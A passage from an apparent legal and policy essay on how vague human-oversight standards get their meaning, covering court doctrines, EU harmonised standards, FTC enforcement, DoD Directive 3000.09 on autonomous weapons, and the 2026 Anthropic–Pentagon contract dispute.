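These doctrines matter only if a dispute reaches a court, and many disputes never will if the agency doesn't enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because the agency had approved the drugs only for medical purposes. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. Challengers can overcome that presumption if the statute sets guidelines for enforcement, but statutes that impose a vague duty of human oversight seldom do. A regulator that never asks how long reviewers spend on files can therefore leave the standard without practical meaning, and patients or job applicants may have no way to make it act.

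They might sue the company instead, if the statute lets them. A federal court will hear the case only if they have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other suspects. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the false alerts only for the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses. By the same reasoning, a patient who lost treatment after a ten-second review has a concrete injury. If the insurer paid the claim after the same kind of review, the patient probably has no such injury, so federal courts will tend to hear challenges to inadequate reviews only when those reviews led to harm.

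An agency must give fair notice of what a vague standard requires before it punishes anyone for violating it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Federal Communications Commission had acted against broadcasters for isolated swear words and a brief scene of nudity, and had fined ABC stations about $1.24 million over the nudity. The Supreme Court set aside the Commission's orders because it had announced its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. The Court did not decide whether the indecency policy was constitutional. Non-binding guidance can therefore help give notice, apart from any weight courts give it under *Skidmore*. An insurer that has read a regulator's guidance on rushed reviews would find it harder to argue that it had no warning.

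### Why courts rarely review military policy

The obstacles are greater when the standard governs weapons. The APA's judicial review provisions exclude "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". Its rulemaking provisions exempt military functions, so the Department of Defense need not invite public comment before it adopts a weapons policy. A court may also hold that the law commits a decision to the agency's discretion, especially if no statute gives the court a standard to apply.

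Judges have added their own limits on reviewing military decisions. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), the Supreme Court refused to supervise the training and weapons of the Ohio National Guard after its soldiers had killed four students at Kent State University. The Court called these matters professional military judgments under the control of elected officials. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), relatives of two men killed by a drone strike in Yemen argued that the strike had been unlawful. A federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the other branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that opinion and a separate one, in which she called congressional oversight of such strikes a joke.

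Courts hear some claims by service members about their own treatment, though the government may still prevail, at least temporarily. In 2025 a district court ordered the temporary reinstatement of service members removed because of gender dysphoria, but the Supreme Court suspended the order, as Hickman and colleagues report. Someone who objects to how much judgment a weapon leaves to its operator has a much weaker claim to a hearing. The Pentagon's own officials will therefore probably make the final decision about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, unless Congress intervenes.

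### European courts and standards bodies

The Court of Justice of the European Union normally gives a term in EU law one meaning for all member states. It considers the law's wording, context and purpose, and it need not defer to the European Commission or a national regulator. In *Jaeger* (2003), a case much like *Skidmore*, it had to decide whether a German hospital doctor was working while on call, even during the hours when the doctor could sleep in a room at the hospital. The Court held that all of the on-call time was "working time" and that member states could not define the term more narrowly.

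The Court usually receives such questions from national courts, which pause their cases while they wait for an answer. This begins only after somebody has sued, and it often takes more than a year. Companies need to design their products much sooner, and for many products EU legislation gives them another source of detail.

Under this system, legislators write broad "essential requirements", and the Commission asks one of three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write technical specifications. These organisations are private associations whose committees draw heavily on industry experts. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The text then becomes a harmonised standard. If a company follows it, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption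 of conformity"), though an authority can rebut this presumption. A company may choose another method, but it must then show that the method is adequate. The EU AI Act applies this arrangement to its duty of human oversight.

A presumption can make a voluntary standard hard to refuse, because most companies will follow the standard if that costs less than proving that another design is just as good. The committee's choices will then become the normal meaning of the law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the Act's real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, where civil society groups have little experience or influence. Such a committee is well suited to deciding how quickly a machine must halt after someone presses a stop button. But engineers have no special authority to decide how much thought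 a person should give to rejecting a job applicant, and a committee may avoid that question by asking companies to document their own procedure.

The Court of Justice retains some control over harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective stone used beneath a Dublin youth centre, it held that these standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. It also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the EU to disclose harmonised standards on toy safety, which standards bodies had been selling.

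### "Reasonable" data security

American data security law shows how an agency can give content to a vague duty without first writing detailed rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress has defined an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The definition does not mention passwords or encryption. From the early 2000s, the FTC accused companies, case by case, of failing to take "reasonable" measures to protect personal data, and nearly all of them settled.

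Solove and Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements had come to work like judicial precedents. They studied about 170 complaints on privacy and security, very few of which had led to a court ruling. Each complaint described what a company had done wrong, and the FTC published it with the agreed order. Lawyers read these documents and advised their clients to avoid the same mistakes. Repeated complaints about weak passwords, unencrypted files and untrained staff produced a list of practices the FTC considered unreasonable.

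This resembles a court's case-by-case development of the law, but without a judge. A long series of settlements does not prove that the FTC's reading was correct, because a company may settle when a trial would cost more, even if it thinks the agency is wrong. The FTC first brought a data-security case on unfairness alone in 2005, against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. A federal appeals court did not rule on the agency's authority to bring such cases for another ten years.

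That ruling came in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times and taken payment data from more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power over data security and had never told companies what it required. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice only that its conduct could breach the statute, not to certainty about the FTC's specific expectations. The company could have weighed the likely harm against the cost of better security, particularly after the second attack. The court also pointed to the FTC's published guide for businesses and to its earlier complaints. It found the FTC's settlement orders less useful, because they set out what a company must do in future without establishing that it had broken the law.

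The FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) at a later stage, over the wording of its order. An employee at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice but refused to enforce the order, because nothing in it told the company to do or stop doing anything specific. If the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying the order, each side would bring an expert on reasonable security, and a judge would have to invent the requirement at the hearing meant to punish LabMD for breaching it.

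The FTC responded to the court's objection by writing more detailed orders. In 2020, about fifteen years after *BJ's*, it announced that its orders would include specific safeguards, such as staff training, access controls and encryption, and require a senior manager to certify compliance every year.

A regulator could clarify what counts as "meaningful" human review in the same way, by bringing complaints against companies whose reviewers had no time to read files or no power to overrule the software. In 2023 the FTC took a step in this direction by accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. Employees had confronted customers because of false matches, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to train them properly. But this method needs an agency that keeps bringing cases, and courts may limit its use. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit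 rejected a labour board's order because the board had announced a general policy while deciding a single case, without public rulemaking, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up* (2026).

### How organisations come to define the law

Companies learned what "reasonable" security meant from their own lawyers and consultants as well as from the FTC. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not Murray Edelman, who wrote on symbolic reassurance) argued that advisers like these can change the law itself. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law comes to take its content from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

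Her main example was employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to show compliance. In response, they created policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another, often exaggerating the legal risk of going without them, until the measures seemed normal for a responsible company. Employers then cited them in court, and judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment.

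Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger traced one of these measures in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). Personnel journals had promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits when courts had given that claim little support. The courts later came to accept it. In two 1998 cases, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures.

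*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It recorded whether the judge mentioned the employer's compliance structure, whether the judge treated it as relevant to the outcome, and whether the judge deferred to it, meaning that the judge accepted its presence as evidence of compliance without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when the claim depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

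Human review has the same difficulty, since a signature does not show a judge how carefully the reviewer considered a file. An employer or insurer can therefore practise symbolic compliance, adopting visible measures without changing the practice the law targets. If courts accept those measures, other organisations will have good reason to copy them.

Judges may be right to give credit to some structures, and Edelman did not claim that all of them were empty. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Giving particular people or committees responsibility for diversity led to the broadest gains in the number of women and Black employees in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had much less effect. These results support Edelman's objection to judges who gave credit for a structure without asking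 whether it worked. They also suggest that a named reviewer with real responsibility could be more than a formality.

Her evidence from court opinions has limits too. Most disputes settle, and employers with weak procedures may settle more often, so judges may see a growing share of cases with sound procedures. The rise in deference might then partly reflect better procedures among the employers whose cases reach judges. The history of grievance procedures is stronger evidence for her theory, because employers adopted them before the courts endorsed them, but it covers only one kind of structure.

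Privacy researchers disagree about whether vague law has to end in symbolic compliance. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers said the FTC's open-ended standard and active enforcement had pushed their companies beyond formal compliance, because they could not be sure a checklist would satisfy the agency. Waldman, in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), drew on Edelman's theory and found lawyers and software vendors turning privacy duties into paperwork. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers regarded as leaders in the field, so their interviews may show what a vague standard can achieve at the best companies rather than what it usually achieves.

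Outside inspection seems to affect whether companies keep promises to regulate themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators monitored them heavily, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

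## The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. He directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, and the rewrite kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, and it is not publicly known whether it will keep the phrase.

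### The 2012 and 2023 versions

By 2023, people had misread the directive in opposite ways. Horowitz writes that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials believed autonomous weapons were banned. According to Lawfare, some department leaders treated the directive's extra review as a barrier to developing such weapons at all. The war in Ukraine gave the Pentagon another reason to clarify its policy. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that selects its own targets can keep operating without that link.

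The new version was 24 pages long, up from 15, according to Breaking Defense, and added a flow chart, a working group and a set of ethical principles for AI. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". The two texts mostly support his description, but some of the differences matter.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Weapons "shall be designed" to allow appropriate judgment | Weapons "will be designed" to allow it |
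| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and platforms and do not select humans as targets | Supervised weapons that attack only equipment, now including those that defend drones and uncrewed vessels |
| Armed drones that lose contact with their operators | Semi-autonomous weapons on board must not select new targets | No separate rule, but a weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review unless another exemption covers it |
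| Waiver for urgent need | Covers the senior review's requirements except the legal review | Covers all of the senior review's requirements |

The change to the waiver is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 version separately requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify, and the waiver does not cover that review. Lawyers must therefore still review a weapon even if the Deputy Secretary lets it go ahead without senior officials checking that they have done so.

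### From design to fielding

A service that develops a weapon must first determine whether the weapon is autonomous. It is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The software may still find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects and time the shot. The operator may also select a "specific target group", which the Department of Defense defines as a discrete group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count, so a missile that finds and attacks any tank of that model in an area is autonomous.

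For both kinds, engineers must check the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Testers must also check whether later software changes have damaged a safety feature. These duties are easier to check than the duty to allow appropriate judgment, because a tester can measure, for example, whether a weapon stayed inside a ten-kilometre box.

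Most autonomous weapons then go through two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. Three officials conduct each review. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

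At the first review, the officials have only a design and plans to examine. They must verify that the design would let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that plans for testing exist. They also need a preliminary legal review. At the second review, before fielding, they need evidence that the finished weapon, its controls and the training for it allow appropriate judgment in practice. Testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The service must also have a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. A modified weapon goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved.

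Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at equipment, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. All of these must still allow appropriate human judgment, but they go through the ordinary process for acquiring weapons. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

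The 2023 version created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the department's policy, engineering, acquisition, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the senior officials during a review. It can also advise a service on whether a weapon needs a review, but only if the service asks. A service that wrongly considers its weapon semi-autonomous may see no reason to ask. The main safeguard is that the acquisition under secretary must make sure the department's guidance requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt.

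### Judgment without approval of each strike

None of these steps requires a person to approve each strike, and the directive permits weapons that choose their own targets. Horowitz writes that the directive leaves out "human in the loop" on purpose. He takes appropriate judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. A commander can make that decision before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit.

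One of his examples is an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target and cannot be recalled after launch. The commander who authorises the use of force and the operator who launches the missile both exercise judgment, even though neither chooses the particular aircraft it destroys. In another, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft against enemy bombers, and the aircraft identify the bombers and fire on them. He considers an autonomous tank harder to justify, because it would meet a much greater variety of situations and targets on the ground. He expects it would need more human oversight and a narrower mission.

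Senior officers have described the policy differently. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be involved in the decision to make a lethal attack on a person, which he thought was well within current policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive contains no such requirement. Horowitz notes an exception in a separate document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

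Confusion over whether the directive requires a human in the loop has lasted. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" means approving each action, the statement is wrong about both the directive and actual practice, since the Navy has had guns with an automatic mode for decades. Believing that the directive requires such approval may lead officials to avoid building useful weapons and may falsely reassure the public.

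### Why the United States wanted a flexible word

At the CCW talks in Geneva in 2016, the US delegation described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment would suit every situation. It said the right level could vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the surroundings, and even between functions of the same weapon. American diplomats have also argued in Geneva that judgment differs from control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a machine recommends a strike may have full control of the weapon but exercise hardly any judgment. Partly for this reason, they have resisted "meaningful human control", the phrase many other participants in the talks prefer.

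The argument for flexibility is convincing when a warship is under missile attack. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft close to a ship. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode if more threats arrive than a person can handle. Suppose four missiles appear six kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, so that they will hit in twenty seconds. If the operator needs eight seconds to check each missile, a rule requiring approval for every shot would let two of them through.

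Switching the gun to automatic mode can involve real judgment because the operator already knows most of what matters. The gun will fire only near the ship, at objects flying towards it, and probably for a few minutes. The operator has to consider whether friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, and can switch the automatic mode off.

A swarm of drones sent after tanks is harder to classify. Suppose an operator sees twelve enemy tanks on an empty road and selects them as the target. Because the operator has selected a particular formation, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Before the drones arrive, the tanks scatter, and some drive into a town. If each drone has tracked one tank from the start, the operator's selection arguably still holds. But if the drones lose the tanks and search for vehicles that look like them, they are selecting targets by type, which the directive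 treats as autonomous. The swarm might still be classified as semi-autonomous, because its classification depends on how its designers intended it to work.

The area in which the drones might strike also grows quickly. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within five kilometres of their starting point after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After twenty minutes, that area has quadrupled to about 314 square kilometres. The operator assessed an empty road, and that judgment may be a poor guide to an attack somewhere in this larger area, which includes a town.

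The American explanation gives reasons for treating the swarm differently from the ship's gun, but it does not help to determine how much judgment the swarm requires. The directive's rule on time and area is more useful. If the commander intended an attack on that road within ten minutes, the drones must break off or get new input once they can no longer meet those limits. But the directive sets no maximum, so the commander could have intended an attack anywhere within fifty kilometres over two hours. The weapon's reviewers would still have to decide how wide an area a commander can responsibly authorise in advance.

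### What the reviews add

By 2023, the Pentagon had left "appropriate" undefined for ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new version of the directive an inadequate response to autonomous weapons. It and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the United States to adopt prohibitions in national law. They also asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

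Critics also object to the change from "shall be designed" to "will be designed". Lawyers usually read "shall" as a command, whereas "will" can also express an expectation. The change probably has little effect, since the 2012 version already used "will" for its testing requirements and the 2023 version uses "must" for senior approval. Requiring "sufficient confidence" that weapons work, instead of requiring that this be ensured, is a larger concession on paper. But the new wording may only be more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in war.

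Defenders can reply that the substance of the policy is in the review process. Three senior officials with different responsibilities have to approve a weapon twice, based on test results and legal advice, and they can consider features of the particular weapon that a general definition could not cover. This is a good argument for delegating the decision to these officials, but a weaker one for the claim that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" restrains them.

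Horowitz describes the review as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist", and says any weapon should be able to meet its requirements. He has a reason to play down the burden, since he thinks exaggerated fears of the review are holding back useful weapons. But if he is right, the review mainly adds attention from senior officials to requirements that weapons already face. Human judgment is the checklist item most specific to autonomous weapons, and the directive includes no measure of it.

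His reading of the phrase might also allow almost any weapon if a commander's authorisation is enough, because armed forces do not ordinarily attack without someone's order. The requirement can exclude a weapon only if reviewers take seriously his condition that the decision be "informed" and ask what a commander could know at launch about where the weapon would go and who might be there.

Outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers ask such questions. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department does not publish a list of the weapons its officials have approved, refused or granted a waiver. The Phalanx is publicly known to need no senior review, but outsiders cannot infer from this how officials treat weapons that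 do need one. Even a list without refusals would be hard to interpret, because developers may drop doubtful projects before submitting them.

Congress has given itself somewhat better access. For fiscal year 2026, it enacted a provision that deals with notification of waivers and adds legal reviews to an existing law on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. If the Pentagon reports every waiver, legislators will at least learn how often it skips the process that is supposed to give "appropriate levels of human judgment" its meaning.

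Indirect evidence comes from an October report on military AI projects, including weapons for target recognition, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) says officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. If programmes neglect written guidance, there is less reason to trust that they follow an unwritten understanding of "appropriate", though the audit does not show that any weapon lacked appropriate human judgment.

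### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Secretary of Defense, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts.

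The words "human judgment" do not appear in the memorandum. Its only mention of "appropriate human oversight" is in a claim that America's competitors have little regard for it. The updated directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The policy also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Commanders remain accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that this leaves accountability within the military rather than with outside regulators.

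The Pentagon could keep its old phrase and still satisfy the memorandum. If it replaced judgment with controllability, the effect would depend on the weapon. A missile might pass the present test because a commander decided to launch it, but it would not be controllable if nobody could recall it or correct its course afterwards. A drone that an operator can always stop would be controllable even if nobody had thought carefully about whether to attack. Accountability is also a poor substitute for judgment, since the military can hold a commander responsible for a strike that the commander had no time to consider.

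Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was particularly concerned about the "compressed" timetable. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a hurried revision from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Others wanted the Pentagon to reconsider what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions because people still disagree about what the term means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, even if a separate drone or missile delivers the explosive. In the case of the officer with ninety seconds to approve an AI model's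 target, if the model counted as part of a weapon system, it would have to meet the directive's testing requirements even though a person approved the strike.

Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report from June, says the Pentagon had also revised its doctrine on choosing targets and expected AI to have a larger role in future. A larger role would not necessarily conflict with the directive, which already lets software find and prioritise targets and permits weapons that select their own targets.

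The Pentagon may have missed its September deadline, or it may have issued a new version of the directive without publishing it. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023 on 13 August, and no updated text was public by early December. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new policy may stay secret even if the new directive is published. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is unchanged in the latest public text.

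### A command for autonomous warfare

While the directive's future remained uncertain, the Pentagon began reorganising to use more of the weapons the directive covers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he wanted it to exist by 1 October 2027 and to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a service such as the Army. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. The other eleven direct forces in a region or for a particular function.

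The Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a 30 November memo that set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to the President. The memo added that Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

The plan could weaken a separation the current directive relies on. The services generally design weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders must use them only in the ways reviewers approved. A command that can both acquire weapons and fight with them might design, submit and use them itself, and also make the initial decision about whether a weapon needs review. The three senior officials would still have to approve any weapons submitted to them, unless the updated directive changes their role.

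Hegseth also wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt weapons quickly in response to combat. Under the 2023 version, someone must decide after each change whether the modified weapon differs substantially from the approved one. A command that changed the targeting software of twenty weapons every month would face 240 such decisions a year. On Kaplow's account of rules and standards, having hundreds of similar decisions to make would give the Pentagon a much stronger reason to write down what "appropriate" requires.

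## Attempts to fix the phrase in contracts and statute

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Senate Armed Services Committee each tried to put in writing what the Pentagon had left its own officials to decide. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its Claude models out of fully autonomous weapons. The committee copied "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a draft statute and added more specific duties.

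### What Anthropic wanted and what the Pentagon refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, after the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

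Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not reject such weapons in principle, and said they might one day be critical to national defence. His objection therefore had more to do with the directive's testing rules than with its phrase about judgment. A commander's careful thought before launch won't make a model safe to use if it often mistakes buses for troop carriers.

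The Pentagon's main answer, given by its spokesman Sean Parnell, was that it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it makes operational decisions. He also said that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. Voters can hold elected officials, but not a software company, accountable for how the country fights. If five suppliers each defined full autonomy differently, an officer might have to find out whose model was running before giving an order.

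This is a strong argument against letting a supplier intervene during a battle. It is weaker against a limit both sides accept in advance, because the department would know about it before relying on the product and could buy a different product. Manufacturers already tell armed forces what an engine or a missile cannot safely do. Anthropic presented its limit on weapons in much the same way, although its limit on surveillance was plainly about which uses are acceptable.

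Anthropic's wording would also have left the standard vague. If drones lose track of the tanks an operator selected and search for similar vehicles, Anthropic might call them fully autonomous and the Pentagon might not. A contract that used "fully autonomous" would still have needed a definition of the term, or someone with authority to settle the dispute.

### OpenAI's agreement and the moving bar

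OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and published some of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

A clause like this adds little to the department's existing limits. If policy requires human control of a weapon, the department's own rules already forbid it to hand that control to a model. The clause does let OpenAI complain of a breach of contract if the department breaks those rules. But if the department drops that requirement, the contract stops forbidding the use too, without OpenAI's consent.

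The clause may cover very little even under the 2023 directive, because the directive requires human *judgment*, which American diplomats distinguish from control. On that view, the Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon, run it on an OpenAI model and argue that no policy required human control of it. OpenAI could reply that "human control" in the contract was meant to include the directive's standard, but a clearer clause would prevent this dispute.

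OpenAI said its agreement referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so that later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this more clearly on testing, where it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, than on human control, where it refers to department policy without a date. Tying the agreement to the 2023 directive would protect OpenAI against a weaker version, which might follow from Trump's June order to revise it, but would also preserve the vagueness of the old standard.

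Anthropic's proposed limit, by contrast, did not depend on the department's policy, so a new directive could not have changed it. The Pentagon could reasonably see that as a private company setting a rule for the military, and Anthropic could just as reasonably see a promise of lawful use as adding no limit beyond existing law.

### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations in two courts because they rested on separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

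On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Huamani reported that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and that Anthropic was considering further review.

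Both cases concerned the government's power to label a supplier, so neither judge nor panel had to decide how much human judgment a weapon needs. But the appeals court's reasoning may make human control harder to enforce by contract. A supplier often can't see what the military does with its software on a classified network, so its most dependable way to enforce a limit is to build the limit into the model or remain the model's operator. OpenAI cited such safeguards in defending its agreement, saying it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep its own safety systems in place. The appeals court accepted that a supplier's power over its model could reasonably count as a security risk, at least where the supplier and the department disagree about permitted uses. Suppliers may now be more cautious about using that power and rely instead on contract terms whose breach they would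 struggle to detect.

### The Senate committee's statute

Congress can impose limits that the Pentagon cannot negotiate away. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the bill's section on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

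Section 1647 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) begins with a policy of maximising the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "appropriate human oversight". It then requires the Secretary of Defense to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. The directive's central duty is to design weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment. A drone with well-designed controls could meet that duty even if nobody used them, but the Secretary would then breach the proposed statute.

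The bill also comes close to defining the phrase by stating that appropriate levels of human judgment "shall consist of two levels". A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure to work as designed would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high.

These levels measure danger, and the bill doesn't specify how much human judgment each one requires. A commander who knows that a weapon is at Level 2 still doesn't know whether to approve every strike, watch a screen or only choose the area beforehand. The level does affect testing, because the bill's twelve testing requirements apply in full at Level 2 but at Level 1 only as far as they are relevant to the weapon's functions and surroundings. Few weapons are likely to qualify for Level 1, since the section covers lethal weapons.

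A list of features that weapons must have provides more practical content. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon during its mission, intervene or end its use of force at every stage, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. They must also get enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand it. But all these requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, termination and manual control also apply only "when appropriate given system design".

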